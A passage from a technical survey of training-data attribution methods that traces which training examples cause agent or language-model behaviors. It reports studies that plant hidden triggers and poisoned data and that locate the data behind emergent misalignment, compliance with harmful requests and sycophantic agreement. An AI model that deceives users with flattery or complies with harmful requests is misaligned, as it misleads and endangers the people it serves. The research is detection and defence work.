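Hiraoka and colleagues then used PIToD to repair agents. For each group of experiences, they measured the return using the half of the network not trained on that group, and they kept the best half if it beat the full agent. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the repair raised the average return of the two worst of ten agents from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences involved stumbling or falling.

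It is less clear that deleting harmful experiences caused this improvement. By the end of training, the Hopper agents had 125 groups, so the researchers chose the best of up to 125 random halves. Even if every experience were harmless, one of these halves might well outperform the full agent. Testing the same number of halves that correspond to no group would show how much of the gain comes from this selection. The search also took up to 3 million extra environment steps, twice as many as the longest training runs.

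The researchers also planted a fault in eight other control tasks. Halfway through training, they gave the agent 5,000 experiences with rewards reversed and multiplied by 100. The repairs raised the return, particularly in the task with a swimming fish. In seven of the eight tasks, the planted experiences strongly affected how well the Q-function fitted the data.

Yet when the researchers measured effects on the accuracy of the predicted returns, the planted experiences appeared helpful and some later experiences harmful. The researchers suspect that the planted experiences interfered with learning from the others. An engineer who deleted the experiences that seemed to harm accuracy most would therefore have kept the planted fault. Checking the logged rewards for extreme values would have been a simpler way to find it, as with the −25 reward in CartPole.

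### When the agent collects its own data

PIToD's agents collected their own experiences, but the method treats the collection as fixed. The half of the network that never trained on a bad fall still trained on everything the agent collected afterward, and the agent might have collected different experiences without that fall. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual methods of valuing data require a fixed training set, which an agent that collects its own experiences doesn't have.

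In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) define a leave-one-out effect by removing one use of a sample from one update, then letting training continue with whatever data the changed policy collects. The removal changes the network's weights and therefore all later updates (the optimization effect). It also changes which episodes the agent collects (the sampling effect). In LunarLander, they found samples that seemed harmful in the current round of training but improved the agent in the long run.

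An engineer who plans to delete an episode from the stored data and retrain on the rest should keep the later episodes. But to find out why training went wrong, the engineer should let the robot collect the later episodes again. If the robot had never opened a jammed door by pushing, it might have tried more detours in those episodes and learned to go around locked doors.

If each agent collects new data during training, individual episodes cannot be the components in the coverage table, because the 500th episode of one training run does not exist in any other. Its column would contain a single 1, and no formula could compare agents with and without it. The components would have to be kinds of episodes, such as "opened a door by pushing". For each training run, a coin toss would determine whether the agent learns from episodes of that kind. Comparing the runs would capture the optimization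 and sampling effects together, but every agent in the table would require a complete training run with its own data collection.

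## Influence functions for online reinforcement learning: local scores and RL-IF

Measuring a leave-one-out effect directly requires retraining the agent. PIToD avoids retraining, but only by building the agent in a special way. An influence function estimates the effect from one ordinary training run by calculating how a very small change in the weight of one piece of data would affect the result.

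### Giving one example slightly less weight

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted influence functions from statistics to modern machine learning. The method starts from a fixed set of training examples and a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits an example. Training looks for the parameters (the numbers inside the model) with the lowest average loss.

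Suppose the delivery robot has a single parameter, the number of seconds it pushes against a closed door before turning around. It learns from four demonstrations, in which people pushed for 1, 2, 3 and 10 seconds. If the loss is half the squared difference between the parameter and the demonstration, the best value is the average, 4 seconds. An engineer can estimate the effect of the 10-second demonstration in three steps:

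1. Reduce the demonstration's weight slightly, from 1 to 0.99.
2. Calculate the change in the best parameter. It falls from 4 to about 3.985 seconds, a rate of 1.5 seconds per unit of weight.
3. Calculate the change in the target, the result the engineer cares about. If every second of pushing costs the robot 2 percentage points of successful deliveries, removing the demonstration completely should raise its success rate by 3 points.

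The true effect is 4 points, because the average of the other three demonstrations is 2 seconds, not 2.5. The estimate is too small because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change to the effect of a complete removal. With 1,000 demonstrations, the estimate would be off by only about 0.1%.

For a model with many parameters, the calculation becomes:

```
effect of removing z on the target f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
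```

Here n is the number of examples. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on example z changes as each parameter increases, and ∇f lists the same for the target. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the average loss curves, and so how much the other examples limit a change in the parameters. In the robot's case, ∇L(z) is −6, H is 1 and ∇f is −2, which gives 3.

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Deep networks do not meet this assumption, and the estimates are often poor for them.

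### TracIn and TRAK

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian with a method called TracIn. It adds up the immediate effect of every training step that used an example:

```
TracIn(z) = sum over the steps t that used z of  ηₜ × ∇f(θₜ) · ∇L(θₜ, z)
```

The learning rate ηₜ sets the step size, and θₜ is the parameters at that point. If f is the loss on a test case, a positive score means that training on z reduced this loss.

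TracIn does not account for how changing one training step alters later ones, so it does not estimate the leave-one-out effect. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, removing one may change nothing, but TracIn credits both. Crediting both can be an advantage when a failure is over-determined.

Pruthi and colleagues planted faults in a training set by mislabeling 10% of its images, then used TracIn to rank each image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. An example's influence on its own loss depends only on the size of its gradient and the learning rate, so the test shows that TracIn can find outliers, but not that it can connect a particular mistake to the data that caused it.

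TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, developed, treats a network as if it were a much simpler classifier whose inputs are gradients. For one trained model with two possible answers, the score is:

```
TRAK(z) = φ(target) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)
```

Here φ is the gradient of the model's output, compressed by a random projection. The table Φ holds these gradients for all training examples, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct label of z. An example scores high if its gradient resembles the target's, few other examples have similar gradients, and the model has not yet fully learned it. In two tests, TRAK predicted the effects of changing the data as well as datamodels did and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

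### Comparing scores with retraining

Park and colleagues also proposed a test for such methods, the linear datamodeling score:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. The total is the method's prediction.
3. Train a model on each subset and measure the target.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

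A perfect ordering gives 1 and random scores give about 0. Adding up scores assumes that examples have separate effects, so a method that does this cannot fully represent a case where any one of three episodes is enough to make the robot fail.

On fixed datasets, the best methods now make predictions whose correlation with the results of retraining is close to 1. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence function exactly by following the effect of each example's weight through every step of training. When they removed random 1% portions of an image dataset, their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They kept the starting weights and the order of the data the same across retrainings, which removes most of the noise. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the underlying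 calculation takes about as much computation as training.

*GUILD* (2026) uses this exact method for policies that learn from fixed data by imitating recorded demonstrations, and scores each trajectory.

### Why online training is different

In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own training data as it learns. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms, works in rounds. In each round, the agent fills a buffer with records of its steps, trains on them several times, and then discards them.

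Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Online reinforcement learning conflicts with the assumptions behind influence functions in two ways. First, the final policy does not minimize the loss on any single dataset, because each round has its own dataset. Second, removing a record changes the data that the agent collects in later rounds. MAGIC and TracIn can follow the parameters through training, but they treat the later data as fixed.

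### Scoring the latest buffer

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at only one round at a time. Within a round, the buffer is fixed. They score each record with a version of TracIn:

```
score(z) = sum over the round's steps that used z of  ∇f · ∇(PPO objective for z)
```

PPO maximizes its objective, so a positive score means that the record moved the policy toward the target. They use two targets:

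- The action target is the log probability of one action in one state, such as pushing at the locked door. High-scoring records made the action more likely.
- The return target is the average, over the records in the buffer, of the action's log probability multiplied by its advantage estimate. It rises when the policy shifts toward actions that seem better than average.

With the return target, the researchers examined the most harmful records in FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes. Many of these records had misleading advantage estimates, which rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal or penalized it for moving closer. To check the estimates, the researchers ran the policy many times from the same states and actions and averaged the results. Many of the estimates had the wrong sign and a large error.

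This is more useful to an engineer than a ranking alone, because it suggests that the fault lies in the advantage estimates and not in the experiences. To test this, the researchers removed records whose estimates had the wrong sign, without using influence scores. In FrozenLake, this improved training about as much as removing records by influence. In MiniGrid, it made training worse than ordinary PPO, perhaps because the agent rarely revisited the same state and the researchers could not reliably tell which estimates were wrong.

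The return target has a weakness as a tool for finding faults, because it uses advantage estimates from the same buffer it scores. A record gets a low score when it conflicts with the rest of the buffer, so a low score is informative only if most of the buffer is right. The −25 reward that Morán and colleagues planted in CartPole would distort both the records and the target. Records that taught the agent to avoid a good pole angle would then look helpful. Hu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in Highway, a driving task. In a round where ordinary training made the policy worse, removing the records scored as harmful lowered the return further.

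The action target is better suited to explaining a single behavior. In Highway, Hu and colleagues followed how the agent learned to slow down behind another car. In early rounds, the highest-scoring records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the situation. Later, records from similar situations, with a car close ahead, scored highest. Once the agent had learned the behavior, nearly all scores were close to zero and were mostly noise.

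An engineer therefore has to examine the round in which the robot learned the behavior. If the robot learned to push at locked doors in round 20, the buffer from round 200 will probably do little to explain why. PPO normally discards earlier buffers, so the engineer must have saved them, along with the policy from each round.

### Removing harmful records from each round

Hu and colleagues also tested their scores by removing all records with negative scores from one round, then repeating that round's training from the same starting policy. The return was usually higher than after training on the full buffer, whereas removing a similar number of random records usually lowered it. This is good evidence that the removed records were harmful as a group, at least in the short term.

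They then filtered the data in every round, a method they call iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). Across six tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. It also worked when they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, removing about half of the data in each round and cutting the total running time to about a quarter.

The gains on the six tasks are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used each task's own results to choose how much to remove. They removed half of the records with negative scores in three tasks, but only 12.5% or 6.25% in the others. In LunarLander, removing 12.5% reduced the number of rounds needed by 28% on average, compared with only 9% when all of them were removed. Many records with negative scores therefore seem to be harmless or even useful in combination with others.

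Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score does not predict how the finished agent would behave if a record had been missing.

### Following a record through later rounds

RL-IF, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to make this prediction. It estimates the leave-one-out effect of a single use of a record.

Removing the record z from an update changes the parameters by a small amount Δ, and RL-IF follows this change to the end of training:

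```
at the update that used z:     Δ = (η/b) × ∇L(z)
at each later update:          new Δ = A × (previous Δ) + B × (Δ at the start of the round)
at the end of training:        score = ∇f · Δ
```

Here b is the number of records in an update. The matrix A represents the optimization effect, which is the change in later updates, and B represents the sampling effect, which is the change in the data the agent collects. B is zero for the rest of the round that used z, because the agent has already collected that round's data.

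An invented example with one parameter and one update per round shows why B could matter. If A is 0.9 and B is 0, the change shrinks by a tenth each round, and 35% of it remains after ten rounds. If A is still 0.9 but B is 0.3, the change grows by a fifth each round and is more than six times its original size after ten. Such growth could happen if a robot that pushes more often also collects more records in which pushing worked.

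In practice, Liu and colleagues simplify the sampling effect in RL-IF by calculating how the change affects the probability of each action in the states the agent visited, but not how often the agent reaches those states. If a robot opens a door and enters a new corridor, the new states may be the most important part of the effect.

RL-IF works backward from the final policy, so a single pass through the saved training run scores every record. It reverses only the sign of the target that Hu and colleagues use for filtering. The target is the negative of the expected improvement in return, so a negative score still marks a record whose removal should help.

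The LunarLander samples that seemed harmful at first but helped in the long run steadied the lander. Liu and colleagues also found a more general bias, with short-term scores overestimating the long-term value of samples from late in an episode. An engineer who trusted the short-term scores might delete samples that help the agent learn to land.

### How well RL-IF predicts the effect of removal

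Liu and colleagues calculated the linear datamodeling score for two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records from two consecutive rounds of training. For each subset, they repeated the training 32 times with newly collected data and averaged the results.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
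| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both robots, but all the correlations are low. A rank correlation of about 0.2 means that the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the measured ranks. The comparison with MAGIC's 0.96 is not quite fair, because even the average of 32 training runs varies by chance, and this noise must lower the correlations somewhat. RL-IF's lead over TracIn is uncertain, because the averages come from three random seeds and TracIn's score on Ant has a standard error of 0.10.

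The test also provides little evidence about single records, because each subset contained as many records as the agent collects in a whole round. A method can predict the effect of removing thousands of records without being able to identify the one that matters.

Including the sampling effect made no visible difference, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization effect is often sufficient on its own. But with only two rounds, a removed record can influence data collection just once, so the result does not show that the sampling effect stays small over hundreds of rounds. They also proved a limit on the size of the sampling effect, but the proof assumes a learning rate that shrinks steadily in the rounds after the record.

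In FrozenLake, the sampling effect did seem to matter. Liu and colleagues removed individual records and compared the scores with the measured effects, again over two rounds. The correlation was 0.69 for the full version of RL-IF, 0.46 without the sampling effect and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two estimates have standard errors of about 0.16, so their order could easily be due to chance. The learning rate in FrozenLake was 50 times as high as for the two robots, so each update changed the policy more.

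### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the errors of methods that follow an example's effect through training. They removed examples from single updates, completed the training, and compared the true effects with the estimates. All their tests used fixed datasets, so sampling effects did not complicate the comparison.

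One large source of error was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most attribution formulas assume plain gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Modern networks usually use Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust each parameter's step size according to earlier gradients, so removing one example also changes the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for this. The table shows the rank correlation between its estimates and the true effects.

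| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but it still failed at high learning rates. The remaining error came mostly from the linear approximation, which also made the estimate for the robot's four demonstrations too small. Each update adds error, larger updates add more, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. For examples used shortly before the end, the ranking was nearly perfect at every learning rate tested.

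These results probably help explain RL-IF's low scores. Its formula assumes plain gradient descent, but Liu and colleagues trained the Ant and HalfCheetah agents with Adam. RL-IF did best on FrozenLake, where they used plain gradient descent, but FrozenLake is also a much simpler task. Deng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how much a formula for Adam would improve the scores.

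Accumulating errors are a particular problem for tracing failures. An engineer can estimate a record's effect on the next few updates fairly well, but the cause of a failure may be hundreds of rounds back, where the estimates are least reliable.

### Better training as evidence

Liu and colleagues also used RL-IF to filter training data, with a method called RINSE. It trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the return falls, and scores all the records using only the optimization effect. It then retrains from the start of those rounds without some of the most harmful records.

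According to the paper's text, RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average to match ordinary PPO over six tasks. The figures in the paper's table average about 44%, compared with 32% for IIF. The time savings were smaller because RINSE trains twice and calculates the scores. It took 10% to 36% less time than PPO on four tasks, but 3% more on Ant and 16% more on FrozenLake.

These gains are useful, but they are weaker evidence about causes than finding a fault at a known location would be. Training can improve when a filter removes many mildly harmful records, even if it misses the one behind a particular failure. The exact choice of records may also not matter much, since on Ant, RINSE beat ordinary PPO whether it removed 5% of the records with negative scores or all of them.

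Other parts of RINSE may also contribute. Stopping when the return falls keeps bad rounds out of training. With fixed-length windows, progress on Ant and BipedalWalker was slow and erratic. In the test of how much data to remove, the baseline with no removal was ordinary PPO, which neither stops early nor trains a second time. A version of RINSE that did both but removed random records would show how much the influence scores add.

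The filtering experiments also measure average return, but an engineer usually wants to explain one failure. A robot could deliver more parcels after filtering and still push at every locked door. A more direct test would corrupt a few records in an early round, train until the agent shows the resulting fault, and check where those records rank when the target is the faulty action. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a test.

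## Testing attribution on a planted behavior: BehaviorTrace

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, ran a test of this kind on a language model. Early in training, the model earned a bonus for using a made-up word, and Nautiyal then checked whether gradient-based methods could find the responses that had earned it. The test software, BehaviorTrace, is public, so other researchers can try their own methods on it.

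### Planting a word

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The planted behavior was to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does now and then, so Nautiyal first trained the model directly on ten examples of the behavior. After this warm-up came 1,000 steps of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

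```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

As in PPO, training then uses the advantages to make responses more or less likely. If two of four responses earn 8 and two earn 0, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the model.

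Each step used four groups of four responses, for a total of about 16,000 over the whole run. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses received a bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. About 1,400 to 1,500 responses earned the bonus, and an attribution method should find these.

To test whether such responses cause the behavior, Nautiyal retrained the model without them and gave it 20 new frobnitz prompts. In three training runs with different random seeds, the number of answers containing QZXBT fell by seven, three and six (0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 as shares of the 20 prompts). Removing the same number of other responses did not change how many answers contained QZXBT.

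This is good evidence that the boosted responses mattered as a group, but it comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus continued throughout training. Nobody has repeated the check for the version used to test the attribution methods. In one of the earlier runs, the model still answered about 13 of the 20 prompts with QZXBT after the removal, so the warm-up had probably already taught it much of the behavior.

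The check is also weak evidence about individual responses. By step 100 of the main experiment, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so in many groups all four probably did. In those groups, the bonus went to a random few responses. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, training raised the word's probability in some responses and lowered it in others, and these effects would largely cancel. A boosted response in such a group still counts as a right answer, even though it may have taught the model almost nothing about the word.

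### Why gradient size looks like success

Nautiyal first stored one gradient for each training step and ranked the steps with three methods, which were TracIn, GAS (a version of TracIn that compares only the directions of gradients), and a simplified version of TRAK. The target was the gradient for producing QZXBT. As a control, Nautiyal also ranked the steps by gradient size alone, with no target.

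Each method selected as many responses as had earned the bonus. The table shows the percentage of its selections that were right.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| Simplified TRAK | 39.9 | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| TracIn | 40.2 | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| Gradient size only | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Random choice from all steps | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Random choice from the early steps | 47.2 | 46.8 | 43.2 |
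| Best possible | 58.2 | 57.2 | 55.1 |

The three targeted methods did more than four times as well as a random choice from all steps. But the control, gradient size alone, did about as well as they did and beat all three on two of the three seeds. Knowing only that the behavior appeared early and picking responses at random from the early steps would have beaten every method.

GRPO's formula explains the result. A group whose rewards are all equal produces no gradient, while groups with unequal rewards produce updates of roughly similar strength. The bonus made rewards unequal, so steps where it applied tended to have larger gradients. Gradient size can therefore help locate the steps where the model was learning something, but it doesn't identify the behavior being learned.

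When Nautiyal ranked only the early steps, every method scored within three percentage points of chance. This was almost inevitable because Nautiyal stored one gradient per step, so all 16 responses in a step shared a score, like lines of code that every test runs. Even a perfect ranking of the early steps would have scored only about 11 points above chance.

Nautiyal also tested a method based on the local scores of Hu and colleagues. The method found none of the boosted responses because it covered only a late part of training, long after the bonus had ended.

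### Fluency and unstable results

Separating the responses within a step requires a gradient for each one. The training logs did not contain the text of the responses, so Nautiyal used the model saved at step 100 to generate new ones. The test measured how often a response with QZXBT got a higher score than one without it from the same group, where chance is 0.5. This is easier than finding a cause, since a text search would solve it perfectly.

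In the run with seed 2, GAS scored 0.669 and gradient size scored 0.721, but fluency scored 0.724. Fluency is the average log probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in a response. Once nearly all responses contain QZXBT, the model gives a low probability to a response without it, so any score that rises with fluency will seem to detect the planted word.

Nautiyal removed the part of each score that fluency could predict and built a new target from pairs of sentences that were identical except that one contained QZXBT and the other an ordinary word. The table shows the results, including those for a second set of responses from the same saved model for two of the seeds.

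| Seed | GAS, first set | GAS, second set | Gradient size, first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.446 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.526 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | not tested | 0.737 |

With seed 1, the first set of responses would have supported the claim that GAS works, because its 95% confidence interval, 0.548 to 0.700, lay above chance. The second set, from the same model, was consistent with chance. The interval had covered only the variation among responses within one set. Training also varied, since the three final models used QZXBT for 20, 8 and 14 of the 20 test prompts under identical settings. Nautiyal had decided before the experiment that GAS would count as a success only if it clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it did not do so on any of the three seeds.

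Step 100 may have been a poor checkpoint to analyze, because the model had mostly learned the behavior by then. In the Highway driving task, Hu and colleagues' scores had turned into noise once the agent had learned the behavior. A checkpoint from the first few steps after the warm-up might have given a clearer signal, but Nautiyal analyzed single responses only at step 100.

### A signal in the word itself

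One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal found that the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone aligned more closely with a target built from QZXBT as it occurred in the model's real responses than with a target that artificially placed QZXBT at the start of a reply. The cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 for the first target and −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 for the second. A gradient depends on the surrounding text, so a target from the wrong context can point in the wrong direction.

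The gradient of a whole response hides this signal because QZXBT makes up only a few of the response's tokens. The result shows only that gradients for the same word are similar in similar contexts, and an engineer has to know the word to compute them. The model also uses the same parameters to read and write QZXBT, which may increase the similarity. For a behavior spread over a whole response, such as flattery, nobody knows which tokens to examine.

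Nautiyal turned the findings into a checklist for future studies:

- Compare every method with a ranking by gradient size alone.
- Check that there is enough room between chance and the best possible score.
- Make sure that the stored gradients cover the parameters involved in the behavior.
- Build targets from responses in which the behavior really occurs.
- Compare every method with fluency, and correct for fluency.
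- Repeat the test with several training runs and several sets of responses.

The third item comes from a mistake in an early version, which stored only the first 65,536 parameters. The parameters for QZXBT were not among them, so no method could have worked. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, provides a practical way to follow the fourth item. The model writes several responses, a second model scores how strongly each one shows the behavior, and these scores define the target.

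The experiment covered one small model, one algorithm, one word and one way of planting it. Nautiyal tested only one targeted method, GAS, on single responses with the correction for fluency, and that correction assumed a linear relationship. Gradient size may also be less misleading in algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation of each group. The results give good reason to distrust attribution studies without these controls, but they do not show that gradient methods must fail in online training.

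Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) had more practical success with a TracIn-style score in online training in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*. Removing responses whose gradients pointed away from those of good worked solutions improved their language models at mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. Like the gains from IIF and RINSE, this improvement is evidence that the scores help training, but not that they find a behavior's source.

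### Causes that attribution did find

Results are better when the training data is fixed and a limited set of examples causes the behavior. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee planted 6,000 examples of risky financial advice among 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer also gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

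| Method of removal | Planted examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in the model's internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognize a behavior from the model's internal activity, nearly eliminated the misaligned answers. A judge that only read the examples did even better. EK-FAC, a fast approximation of the influence function, barely improved on random removal. It removed slightly more of the planted examples than the method in the row below it but left twice as many misaligned answers. Unless this difference is due to chance, some planted examples did far more harm than others, so the number a method finds does not fully measure how well it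 finds the cause.

Influence functions did better in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), which planted bad medical advice, insecure code, mistakes in mathematics or objectionable opinions in half of a training set. In every case, removing the most influential examples and retraining substantially reduced harmful behavior. Measuring influence on an internal direction that represents "evil", instead of on particular answers, worked better still. Simpler methods that only compared internal activity with this direction were up to 20 times as fast, but sometimes missed the harmful mathematics examples entirely. It is unclear why EK-FAC did so much worse for Rosser and Lee, who used a different model and different data.

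Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, also used gradients successfully, comparing each training example's gradient with those of harmful answers from models with emergent misalignment. Insecure code scored higher than similar but secure code 60% of the time in one model and 87% in another. They then scored all 939,343 examples in a real training set, Tulu 3, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safeguards, a larger improvement than a language-model judge achieved. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, which may be why gradients worked better than reading the text.

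In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger in 5% of the examples in a fixed training set. When they ranked examples by comparing internal activity and the gradients of that activity, nearly all of the top 100 were planted. With ordinary parameter gradients, at most about 10% of the top 100 were planted. Short responses tend to have large gradients whatever they contain, which is another way gradient size can mislead. On planted factual errors, however, 60% to 98% of the influence function's top ten were correct. These figures measure agreement with the planted labels, not the effect of removing the examples.

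Influence functions can also find bad human feedback. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed 4% to 7% of people's judgments between pairs of responses so that they favored long or flattering responses. Influence functions found the reversed judgments better than GPT-4o did. Among 100 unaltered judgments that the method flagged, human reviewers considered 47 wrong.

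Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) is particularly useful evidence because it studies a behavior whose cause nobody planted. OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, had learned to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The behavior appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to train a model to favor the preferred one over the rejected one.

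Researchers at Goodfire, an AI research company, recorded how the model's internal activity differed between its new harmful answers and its old refusals. They averaged this difference over 150 prompts, then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses differed in the same way. In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused.

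Removing the probe's 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. A judge and a gradient method achieved smaller reductions at 30,000 pairs, but both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. The retraining results show that the 30,000 pairs contributed to the behavior as a group, but not which of them mattered most.

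### Causes spread over a whole dataset

The same method failed on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong or questioned its answer. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterward. Removing the 60,000 training pairs that the probe ranked highest did not reduce this rate.

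Blank and colleagues found no examples of sycophantic agreement in the data, and a second selection method did little better than random choice. These results suggest that the cause is diffuse, though the failed ranking alone would not prove it, because the ranking may be bad. They also found a convincing cause above the level of individual examples. In half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every preferred response, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user.

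Training on only these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing the preferred and rejected responses in the same pairs cut the rate to 0.6%. In 15 further experiments with other pairs of models, the more sycophantic the writer of the preferred responses was relative to the other writer, the more sycophantic the student became. The student had apparently learned the difference between the two writers from many small clues, none of which looked sycophantic.

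About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs out of roughly 260,000 were enough to reach the full level of sycophancy. The behavior is therefore heavily over-determined, and every leave-one-out effect would be close to zero. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also found that individual preference pairs were not consistently more sycophantic than individual ordinary training examples.

Causes can also act jointly. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same examples may have little effect in one training set and a strong effect in another, depending on the other data.

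Sometimes the cause is not in the ranked data. Rosser and Lee tried their methods on seven ordinary habits of an assistant, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For nearly all of these habits, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples worked no better than removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make that combination less common in the model's answers. Training only on programming problems still produced most of the habits.

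Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired these habits in earlier training and that any training as an assistant brings them out. If so, the ranking could not include the examples that taught these habits, because nobody searched the earlier training data. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced refusals, and training on programming data alone did not produce them, but adding the top-ranked examples to that data did.

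*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) did search earlier training data. It identified internal features that control emergent misalignment, then found web documents that activate those features. Many of the documents were stories about villains and domination. Changing the features changed the model's behavior, so the features are a cause. The evidence that the documents caused the behavior is weaker, because a document can activate a feature without having contributed to its formation during training.

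When single examples have no measurable effect, an engineer can still rank larger components, such as the models that wrote the data. Goodfire's researchers did this for OLMo 2, whose training pairs came from 20 language models. Dropping every pair that involved the four top-ranked models reduced the harmful behavior by 84%, more than removing or swapping the top-ranked pairs did. But the researchers ranked the models in four ways, each of which gave a different top four, and 84% was the largest reduction from any of them.

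## One worked failure examined by each method

Each method so far has come with its own agents and failures, which makes their results hard to compare, so this section applies them all to one invented example. A walking robot has to cross a marsh. The path forks, and the robot should always take the bridge. It does so in clear weather, but in fog it turns into the swamp. The fault is in its training data, a fixed set of 40 recorded episodes. In four of them, a broken sensor recorded a reward in the swamp that the robot had not earned.

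An engineer who doesn't know this tests the robot 20 times. In ten foggy runs, it enters the swamp every time and fails eight times. In ten clear runs, it takes the bridge every time and fails once.

### Counting where the runs went

The table shows the counts and Ochiai scores for several possible components.

| Component | ef | nf | ep | np | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swamp | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.84 |
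| Turning toward the swamp at the fork | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.84 |
| Fog | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.84 |
| Fork | 9 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0.67 |
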